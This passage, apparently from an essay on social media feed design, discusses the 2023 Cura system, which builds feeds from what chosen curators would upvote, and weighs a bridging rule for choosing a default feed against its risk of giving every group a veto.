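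The problem is deciding who sets the default. *Cura* (2023) describes a system that selects posts for a community according to what chosen members, called curators, would upvote. With six different groups of curators, the system produced six very different feeds from the same political posts. A platform could defend any of them as representing the community. It could also apply the bridging rule here and choose the default whose lowest approval rating from any group is highest. That would stop a majority from imposing its favourite, but it would give every group a veto, including one that objects to accurate news.
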